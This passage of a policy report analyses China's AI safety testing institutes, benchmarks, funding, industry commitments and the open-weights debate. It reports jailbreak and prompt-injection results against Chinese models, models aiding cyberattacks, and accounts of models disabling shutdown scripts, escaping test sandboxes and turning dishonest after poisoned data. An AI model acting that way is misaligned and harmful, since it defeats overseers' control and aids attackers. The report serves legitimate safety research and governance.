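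By July 2026 the association was paying more attention to technical work. It organised a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on evaluation and standards for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, presented his team's work on automated tests of frontier models. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "safety capability maturity model", a type of scale usually used to rate how well developed an organisation's procedures are. The association also pledged to continue research on frontier evaluation and to promote safety standards. This is a wider role than Singer and colleagues saw a year earlier, but the members still appear to do the testing under their own names.

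### The institutes that test models

CAICT, MIIT's think tank, runs the most regular tests. The first round dates to April 2024, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. The round covers models, development platforms, applications, security tools that use AI, and infrastructure. Among other things, CAICT offered to test coding models and AI smartphones and to measure how much coding an AI does by itself.

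Companies choose whether to enter, and a developer with a weak model has good reason to stay out, so the results cannot describe the whole market. Ding also found that CAICT had anonymised most of the results it reported from earlier tests.

CAICT's tests of 15 open-source coding models, published in 2025, went well beyond the questions in the national standard for chatbots. The testers asked models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain what code does. They looked for ordinary failures, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as producing malware. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, reports that CAICT rated two of the models high risk.

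Shanghai AI Laboratory works more directly on dangerous capabilities. It built PACEbench with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences because its researchers thought existing tests of hacking ability were too easy or artificial. In PACEbench, a model faces a network of several computers without knowing which ones are vulnerable. It has to break into one computer to reach the next, and get past real defences. None of the seven frontier models the team tested in 2025 got past defences such as web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website. The team concluded that such models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

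The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made that conclusion out of date. The test is still useful, because the laboratory can run it on each new model and see when the result changes. This is a reason to pay for maintaining good tests as well as inventing new ones.

In May 2026 BAAI released the FlagSafe research platform with partners including three Beijing universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). The platform brings together projects on attacking models ("red teaming"), defending them, and studying their internal workings. Studying internal workings requires access to a model's parameters, so those projects depend on open-weight models or a cooperative developer.

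Other institutes are developing their own methods. In *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究*, a paper led by an electronics testing institute, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) assess a model by its safety capabilities, the kinds of data it handles and its role in a business. They tried the method on a model for the electricity industry. A power company may well find this more useful than a general test, but the score would be hard to compare with one from CAICT or Shanghai. Singer and colleagues also caution that the quality and nature of Chinese evaluations are sometimes unclear.

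### The industry ministry's benchmark and standards committee

On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, called for companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. The centre argued that existing frameworks were inadequate for safety governance and that industry needed a standard testing platform. According to Richard Chen, applications were due on Tuesday, apparently the next day. If so, the centre probably already had most of its partners in mind.

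The benchmark is meant to test six qualities: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers would combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to find failures. They would look for false output, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

The centre also plans for the benchmark to cover 31 risks in five categories. These are the same numbers as in GB/T 45654, the national standard for generative AI services, so the benchmark is very probably a way to automate tests against that standard. Companies could then check each new version of a model more cheaply and in the same way as their competitors. But the benchmark would also have the standard's main weakness, the lack of tests for dangerous capabilities.

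The centre does not appear to have released the planned benchmark yet. Until it does, companies have to rely on their own question banks or on institutes such as CAICT.

MIIT also has a standards committee for AI. Liam Mo reported for Reuters that the committee, announced in 2024, had 41 members, including representatives of Baidu and Peking University, and would cover subjects including large language models and AI risk assessment. It works on industry standards, which a ministry issues for its own sector and which are voluntary under the Standardization Law. Its subjects overlap with those of TC260. Baidu, which helped draft GB/T 45654, can carry experience from one committee to the other, but the two committees could still produce different methods for assessing the same risk.

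### Who pays for safety research

Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework requests research and testing but is not a funding programme. In the framework's principles, TC260 calls for active research into common guidelines for responding to catastrophic AI risks and for deeper exchanges across disciplines and borders.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News in September 2026 that China urgently needed routine professional tests to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of a model's safeguards. He also wanted better methods for risks that involve AI, data security and personal information at once. These are useful research priorities, but he gave no funding figure or date for them.

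The largest published sums support the AI industry as a whole. Shanghai gives companies vouchers worth 1 billion yuan a year for computing power and has set up a pilot AI investment fund of about 10 billion yuan, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026). Companies can spend the vouchers on developing products, so a safety team has to compete with the rest of its company for this computing power.

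Safety researchers also receive ordinary scientific grants. *M3-SafetyBench*, a Chinese benchmark by Yang, Cheng and colleagues that covers general use and education, credits three grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, one from its Beijing counterpart, a fund run by the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and Ant Group, and a national programme for young researchers. The paper lists the grant numbers but no amounts. This mix of grants can pay for a good paper but is less suited to maintaining a benchmark, which needs new questions and repeated tests long after the paper appears.

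Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2026) also called for entries to a catalogue of cybersecurity innovations in 14 fields, including the protection of AI agents and tools for safety evaluation. Applicants had until 24 September 2026, and the commission planned to publish the catalogue in the last quarter of the year. Entries must be finished work from 2024 or later and show market competitiveness or potential for industrial use. The catalogue may therefore help companies sell products such as filters for AI output, but it will do little for longer-term research, such as a two-year study of why models deceive their evaluators.

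For comparison, Singer and colleagues put the British institute's initial budget at £50 million a year and its full-time staff at more than 100. China may well spend more across its universities, laboratories and companies. But without a central budget or published totals, nobody outside government can tell how much goes to frontier risks.

### Choosing questions and getting access

Coordinated research starts with agreeing on what to study. In November 2025, CAICT published a method for this that ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over a much more advanced AI would be very severe, but it gets medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring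 and preparation for it.

This ranking is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but it can go out of date quickly. Less than a year after CAICT published it, TC260 was describing models that disabled shutdown scripts and broke out of their test environments. Yao's list, presented at the July workshop, includes misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion", while the ministry's benchmark has 31 risks. CnAISDA would be a natural place to reconcile these lists, since both Yao's university and CAICT belong to it. However, it has not published a common research agenda with deadlines and a body responsible for each question.

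Rivalry between agencies could easily prevent such an agenda. Each ministry's institutes will tend to study the risks that their ministry already handles, so a danger that no ministry handles, such as a model that hides its abilities from evaluators, could have no sponsor. Secrecy also limits which risks a public network can study. Its researchers can discuss in general terms whether AI helps people build weapons, but the most informative tests would involve knowledge that the state does not want to spread.

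Researchers also need access to the models. China has an advantage here because many of its developers publish their models' weights, so any university with enough computers can test them without asking permission. But this access comes only after release, and it may become less common if other companies follow Alibaba in withholding the weights of their best models.

Outside researchers need an invitation to test unreleased models. China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, according to a summary in Ding's newsletter of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law. The American developer Anthropic has urged placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

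Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's July speech would most likely lead to more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what providers can release. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies was more cautious in the same collection, waiting to see whether the speech would speed up technical safety research or increase state control over the industry. The two are easy to confuse because a new approval procedure can look like a safety measure without producing new knowledge about models.

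Access to a model is of little use without the computing power to run it. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a weekly bulletin from a national engineering centre for industrial security. At one byte per parameter, a single copy needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, or 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A laboratory would need many more chips to run hundreds of copies in parallel and see what they do in long tasks.

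China has the computing power for shared safety testing. Its AI computing capacity was 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, the second largest in the world, according to an earlier issue of the bulletin. In July it completed its first cluster of 100,000 chips made entirely in China, according to another issue. Shanghai's platform for sharing computing power can draw on 140,000 petaflops. If the city reserved 1% of that for safety tests, researchers would have 1,400 petaflops, roughly equal to a thousand or more top-end chips. Nobody appears to have proposed such a reserve, and companies that are short of chips would probably resist it. American export controls make the shortage worse, and BAAI, one of the institutes that would do the testing, is on the US government's list of restricted buyers.

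### Running common tests and repeating results

Several Chinese institutes test for the same kinds of danger but use different scales. A regulator cannot tell from a "medium" rating by CAICT whether the model would be in the yellow zone of Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, or which of TC260's five levels an application built on it should have.

A common scale would not be enough, because the result also depends on the conditions of the test. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a server in one attempt. If one laboratory allows a single attempt, it will report a success rate of about 20%. If another allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, it will report:

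1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Both laboratories would be correct, but a newspaper or a regulator might conclude that one of them had found a much more dangerous model. The laboratories need to agree on the number of attempts, the tools available, the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards are switched on. A network such as CnAISDA could do this tedious work without any new legal power.

China can organise shared exercises on a large scale. In 2026, 251 teams from 151 organisations took part in national trials of AI for cyber defence, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo. The teams looked for software flaws, detected attacks, analysed security logs and identified suspicious behaviour by AI agents. The trials tested whether AI can protect networks, not whether a particular model is safe, but the organisers could use much of the same equipment for both kinds of test.

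Developers could also tune their models to a common test, as they can to the national standard. The risk is especially clear for the ministry's benchmark because the centre invited companies to help build it, so their engineers could learn the questions, or at least their style, long before the first test. To reduce this risk, companies could help choose the risks and the format while a separate team writes the final questions and keeps them private. The testers could then compare a model's scores on public and private questions. If a model scores 97% on the public questions and 85% on equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained it for the test.

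Repeating a test is the simplest way to catch mistakes. Because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI release models with open weights, anyone can in principle download them and repeat CAICT's tests. But CAICT often anonymises its results, which prevents this. It has reported that harmful output from one domestic reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. Without the model's name, other researchers cannot check the figure, nor can users avoid the model. Companies may agree to take part only if their models are not named, in which case CAICT has given up some scientific value to secure their participation.

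Laboratories also need to know how closely two results should agree. If 90% of a model's answers are truly acceptable and two laboratories each ask it 1,000 different random questions, their scores will usually differ by less than 2.6 percentage points by chance. With 300 questions each, that range grows to almost five points. A larger difference suggests that something else has changed, such as the model version or how assessors judge the answers. Repeating tests takes time and seldom leads to a prominent paper, so it is one of the first things laboratories drop when it has no dedicated funding.

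### Sharing incidents and vulnerabilities

China's rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report to the authorities. Researchers and other developers also need this information, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. Tang Ning, a director of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV News that trade bodies could publish collections of AI safety cases and pass incident notices to security firms and the organisations that use their products. These services would be voluntary, and a company that has just lost customers' data will be reluctant to share the details with competitors.

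Researchers at Peking University found that a harmless-looking computer science question about paths in a tree could send DeepSeek's R1 model into endless reasoning. An attacker could use such a question to tie up a company's servers. Because R1 has open weights, many organisations run their own copies, and DeepSeek may not know who they are. Wider sharing matters because a private message to DeepSeek would protect only some of the people at risk.

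Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to MIIT within two days. The rules also restrict what researchers may publish before a fix is ready, and they forbid passing undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. This reporting system suits ordinary bugs in the software that runs a model but is poorly suited to prompts that make a model misbehave, because there may be no complete fix and the same prompt may work on a competitor's model.

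State secrecy is a further obstacle. A test that shows how an AI breaks into power stations is as valuable to an intelligence service as it is to the people who defend them, so officials may decide it is safest to tell nobody else. A workable arrangement would need at least two versions of each report, a full one for the authorities and the affected companies, and a short one for other laboratories that describes the behaviour to look for.

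The Framework's plans for regulatory sandboxes could make companies less reluctant to share failures. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product, unlike the sealed computer environment in which engineers test a model. According to OhmyNews, the third edition's plans include entry criteria for each field and conditions under which participants would be exempt from liability. If prompt sharing of failures were one of those conditions, companies would have a good reason to do it, but a regulator would first have to put the exemption into a binding rule.

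### From findings to standards and decisions

Turning research into standards is probably the strongest step, because the institutes that test models often help to write the standards. In January 2026 TC260 published a draft guide to the safe use of AI and named 22 organisations among its drafters. They include the research centre that is building MIIT's benchmark, the national computer emergency centre, the CAC's data and technology centre, two large banks, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group. If the benchmark reveals a new kind of failure, people who understand it will already be among the drafters when TC260 revises the guide.

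Tang described a longer route, in which users and security firms first agree on standards within their own association, and some of these later become industry or national standards. This lets people try an idea on a small scale before others have to follow it. It can also be slow, and companies get a chance at each stage to remove expensive or embarrassing tests. MIIT's committee and TC260 could also adopt competing versions, which would let companies choose the easier one.

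Agents will be an early test of this step. The planned mandatory standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求), will need test methods that give the same result in different laboratories. The drafters could take some of these from BAAI's red teaming or from PACEbench. If no tested method exists for a danger, they will have to leave that danger out or write a requirement too vague to enforce.

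The last step is to get a finding to someone who can act on it. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research told CCTV News that the Framework combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and reviews or spot checks by regulators. The filing system provides much of this for public chatbots. But when a frontier model is still in the laboratory, self-assessment depends on the developer's judgement and third-party checks require its consent, so a regulator may have nothing to check.

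Divisions between agencies can also slow a warning. CAICT and the benchmark centre belong to MIIT, while the CAC runs the filing system. CAICT listed cooperation in governance among the industry's main challenges, according to Taibo's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026). If a CAICT tester found that an unreleased model copies itself to other machines when someone tries to shut it down, the tester could tell the developer and MIIT. But none of the AI rules identifies a test result that must be reported to the CAC or the State Council, or sets a deadline for their reply. Personal contacts may well fill this gap in practice, but they are an unreliable basis for a decision that could cost a company a great deal of money.

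### A network or one national institute

The best argument for a network is that China already has one. Tsinghua, CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory have the staff and methods, and they can start work without waiting for a law. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations. A network also protects research from the blind spots of any single institute. If three independent tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time:

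0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

This advantage depends on the three laboratories testing independently. If they all use the same public questions, or all avoid a subject because it is politically sensitive, they will tend to make the same mistakes. In a good network, the laboratories would therefore share test conditions and results but keep some questions and methods separate.

A shared testing network would need a permanent secretariat with its own budget, which CnAISDA did not appear to have in 2025. It would also need reserved computing power, money to repeat others' tests, and an agreement that members can publish unwelcome results about a named model. The CAC and MIIT would have to accept the same results, or companies would still face two sets of tests. None of this requires new powers over developers, so the government could arrange most of it within a year if the ministries agreed.

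The argument for one national institute rests on the limits of voluntary cooperation. A developer can refuse a network's request to test a model before release, and if the network misses a danger, no member is clearly responsible. A law could allow an institute to test the most capable models in the developer's laboratory, and require it to protect trade secrets and report certain results by a fixed deadline. The institute would also give companies one place to report dangerous behaviour.

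Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considers China's present system of AI regulation fragmented, with poor coordination and unclear authority, and wants comprehensive AI legislation. He also proposes letting the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This power would be hard to use well without a trusted body to supply the evidence. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal experts disagree about whether a comprehensive AI law is needed.

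The government body an institute reports to would matter almost as much as its powers. Under the CAC, it might spend most of its time on content. Under MIIT, it would belong to the ministry responsible for the industry's growth, and under the state security ministry, its findings might never reach other researchers. Placing it directly under the State Council would better avoid these problems, but several ministries would have to give up influence. The institute would also need salaries competitive with those at AI companies, secure facilities for unreleased models, and enough chips to run them. If it had the only official tests, developers would soon learn to pass them.

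The network is the better way to do the research, and it is worth strengthening whatever happens to the AI law. It lacks a right of access to models before release and a duty to pass on the most serious findings. A law could provide both without creating a large new institute. It could authorise several laboratories to run the tests, require at least two of them to examine each of the most capable models, and name a small office under the State Council to receive the results. CAICT could be one of the testers, but it should not make the final decision on a release while it remains part of the ministry that promotes the industry.

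## What Chinese developers do and how their models test

Because no outside tester in China can demand access to a model before its release, much depends on what developers do voluntarily. Most large developers have signed the same safety commitments, and a few have written rules for their own models. But tests by Chinese, British and American institutes have found that several leading Chinese models readily help with cyberattacks.

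### The industry commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). CAICT drafted the text through the alliance. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu (now Z.AI) and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot was not on the first list. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories.

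The signatories made six promises:

1. To appoint a leader and a specialised team for safety, and to manage risk throughout development and deployment.
2. To test models before each release or update, with red teams trying to make them fail.
3. To protect training data from poisoning and users' data from leaks.
4. To search their software and hardware for weaknesses and prepare for incidents.
5. To inform the public of each model's abilities, limits and risks.
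6. To study frontier dangers, including uncontrollable behaviour in agents and robots, and share the findings.

A company could keep most of these promises without delaying a product. The text sets no pass mark for the tests and specifies no result that would stop a release. Each company is supposed to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but it chooses the level itself.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. It also compared them with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit, which three Chinese firms had signed. Both cover transparency and research, but the Seoul text puts more weight on defining risk thresholds. Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) described the same convergence, though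 similar promises are poor evidence that the companies behave similarly.

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. In July 2025, 18 companies reported what they had done under the six headings, but nobody appears to have published an independent audit of their work. CAICT also issued an expanded framework that month, which added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks.

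People close to the industry know that this is a weakness. Experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which calls for coordinated verification so that others can check, compare and track safety commitments over time. The report does not represent the views of those companies, but its call for such checks suggests that good ones do not yet exist. The report also assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses, so the problem is not unique to China.

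CAICT also finds that in large firms, AI safety usually belongs to one business department, although the work requires cooperation from engineers, lawyers and IT staff across the group. It describes the problem as 小部门难以撬动大集团, roughly "a small department can hardly move a large group". So even if a company has the safety team it promised, that team may be unable to hold back a launch.

### What individual companies publish

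Many developers now have a safety framework, a corporate policy that typically sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the conditions for a pause. Outsiders can check a company's promises more easily when it has written down what it will do if a model fails a particular test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks in December 2025, all based outside China.

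Z.AI and the research group Concordia AI wrote what is now the most detailed Chinese company document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It is a companion to Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework of red and yellow lines, which it adapts to models whose weights anyone can download. Under it, a developer may publish the weights of a model in the green zone. The developer should restrict access or release the model in stages in the yellow zone, and suspend the release in the red zone.

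Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the danger of misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is good evidence that a Chinese developer can slow down an open release without giving it up.

Z.AI's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in rules that permit them. Some of the framework's advice conflicts with that interest, which makes it more credible. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because attackers can modify it and the developer cannot monitor its use. They also want developers to test both the version they plan to publish and the most dangerous version a skilled attacker could make from it.

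The framework is less strict about where the threshold lies. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that weighs the model's capabilities, likely users and surroundings against society's ability to withstand the harm. These considerations are sensible, but a developer that wants to publish can always argue that society is resilient enough, and an outsider would find it hard to prove otherwise.

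DeepSeek has its own policy on releasing powerful weights. It also submitted its paper on the R1 model to peer review, and *Nature* published it in September 2025. Tse and colleagues list peer review among the good practices for open releases. They also conclude from R1 that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

Less is public about thresholds at Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Tencent. CAICT reports that Alibaba has set compliance points for personal data, content, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life, and that Alibaba and Tencent both have internal bodies for AI safety. These arrangements suit the legal duties of a chatbot provider, but outsiders cannot tell from them what either company would do if an unreleased model became capable of attacking power stations.

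Chinese developers have received poor grades in independent safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 its reviewers gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F. In December 2025 they gave DeepSeek and Z.AI a D, the same grade as Meta and xAI, and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C-plus.

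These grades depend heavily on what a company publishes. The institute noted in July 2025 that it was scoring self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese developers already work under AI regulations. A low grade can therefore mean that a company is careless or only that it publishes little, so tests of the models themselves are better evidence.

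### Tests by Chinese institutes

In 2025, CAICT tested 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to AI Safety in China. When the testers simulated users without expert skills, they got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated attack prompts and resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

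CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes the AI industry and has no obvious reason to make Chinese models look worse than they are, so its findings on misuse deserve considerable weight. It also reports false output in more than 10% of language models' answers and more than 30% of answers from models that also handle images or sound.

Most Chinese benchmarks check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, as CAICT acknowledges. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* is an exception. The first version (2025) covered seven areas of severe risk and found that no model had crossed a red line. The February 2026 update (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covered five of those areas: cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It did not repeat the tests on biological and chemical weapons or on collusion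 between agents.

Liu and colleagues chose 13 models. Eight are Chinese: two each from Alibaba and ByteDance, and one each from MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The other five are from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek is missing, although its models are widely used.

The cyberattack tests used an enlarged version of PACEbench, with 32 simulated environments. In 17 of them the model attacked a single vulnerable computer (A in the formula below). Seven had several computers, usually with safe ones mixed in (B), five required the model to use one computer to reach the next (C), and three put a firewall in front of the target (D). A model had five attempts at each task and succeeded if any attempt recovered a hidden piece of text. Liu and colleagues then combined the success rates:

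Score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

The table gives the results for the ten models that they report.

| Model | Single target (A) | Several targets (B) | Chained targets (C) | Behind a firewall (D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
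| Doubao-seed-1.8 (ByteDance) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

The best Chinese models scored a little over half as much as the best American one, and about the same as Google's. Every model did worse when it had to find the vulnerable computer among several. None completed the longest attack, which required breaking into one network and then moving to another. Some got into the first computer but then lost track of the overall goal or failed to use what they had found.

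The report contains some contradictions. According to its text, every model failed against the firewalls, but its table lists one success in three for three of them. Without that success, MiniMax-M2.1's score would drop from 0.153 to about 0.086. The text also describes Seed-OSS-36B as the weakest model, although two others scored lower. A score of 0.067 is impossible on five pass-or-fail tasks, so the testers must have given partial credit, which their stated rule does not mention. The broad ranking is probably sound, but small differences between models mean little.

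Liu and colleagues found that models could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when flawed examples made up 1% to 5% of the data. China's national standard for generative AI lets a provider pass with up to 4% unacceptable items in the hand-checked sample of training data. The figures are not directly comparable, because the study looked at later training on a small dataset, while the standard covers all of a model's training data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a 96% pass rate is safe.

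The proposed remedies had mixed success. A new training method cut others' influence on models' opinions by as much as 62%, with no loss of general ability. Written safety reminders did much less for agents that develop bad habits as they add to their own memory and tools. Liu and colleagues call this protection superficial, and their finding casts some doubt on any agent rule that a developer could satisfy by adding instructions to the prompt.

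The study covers only models available by 31 January 2026, and its cyber results were out of date within six months.

### Tests by the British and American governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, and published the results on 23 July 2026 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. The testers used two tasks, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes in detail.

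The first task was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measured how far each model got towards a working attack when given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The other task simulated an attack on a company with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
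|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the company attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company in one of its ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from well under 1% to about 45%. But one success shows that the model can do it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. The simulated company had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so a real company would be harder to attack.

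The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but the public versions have safeguards on. The table therefore compares what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. A criminal with no special access might find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger American model that refuses to help.

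In September 2025, CAISI reported similar results from an earlier test, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted in their task.

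CAISI may have an interest in such results. It is part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls against China and promotes American AI abroad. When CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited them as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A tester with this interest could choose tasks or comparisons that favour American products, even if it ran each test honestly.

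The Kimi K3 results are fairly strong evidence despite this. Britain took part, a university designed one of the tests, and anyone with enough chips can download the model and try to reproduce the results. CAICT's results are even better corroboration, because a Chinese state institute found the same weakness in other Chinese models even though it had reason to prefer the opposite result. The finding that Chinese open-weight models have had poor safeguards against cyber misuse is therefore better supported than most findings about them.

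There is less evidence on control during testing. In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment developed by the British institute, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

Moonshot and Tencent cut their new models' cyber abilities in November, which suggests that practice may be improving. But nobody appears to have repeated the July tests on those models.

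### The dispute over open weights

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and the test results have intensified a long-running debate over whether they should. Supporters say that open weights allow inspection, aid defence and widen access. Critics say that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall a model once it is released.

The case for inspection is strong because open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims without its consent. However, most developers do not publish their training data or code, so outsiders can examine the finished model but cannot reproduce it.

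Developers also argue that security teams can adapt open models for defence. In the best example, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July when restricted American models were less helpful, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This one case shows that blunt restrictions can hurt defenders, but not that model weights have to be public, since an American company could have given a vetted security team a less restricted model. However, an American company would then decide who passes the vetting, which is a difficulty for a defender in Jakarta or Nairobi.

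Wide access is the easiest benefit to demonstrate. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of all use on the service in late 2025. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep patients' records there. A small company can adapt one to a language that the large developers neglect. Usage figures do not measure how much these models help people, but so many people would not choose them if they had no value.

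The critics are right that safeguards can be removed, and much of the evidence is in Z.AI's own framework. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. An attacker does not have to write the examples, because the model can produce them. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but other researchers restored it by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Customising a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

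The most durable defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start. Models trained this way resist later tampering much better and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. However, an attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. This defence also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, since the skills a model needs to find flaws in software are close to the ones programmers pay for.

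Supporters reply that the largest models are expensive to run and modify, which limits the danger to groups with money and expertise. This is a fair point about a model the size of Kimi K3, but one capable group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. An attacker might not even need to remove Kimi K3's safeguards, since the unmodified model already helped the testers with their attacks.

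Neither side disputes that an open release is irreversible. A staged release like that of GLM-5.3 gives the developer time to find problems before the weights are released, but offers no protection afterward. Small risks can also accumulate over a series of releases that each look acceptable. AISI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Defenders therefore have roughly that long to fix the flaws a new closed model can find before an open model can find them too.

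The lag matters because the leading closed models already have dangerous cyberattack abilities. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists broadly expect abilities on the level of Anthropic's Mythos to spread and cause disruption within months, in some cases through open models with ineffective safeguards. This forecast could prove too pessimistic, especially if developers keep removing such abilities before release.

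The evidence is weakest on loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That reasonably describes the research so far, but a lack of evidence is less reassuring when a mistake would be irreversible.

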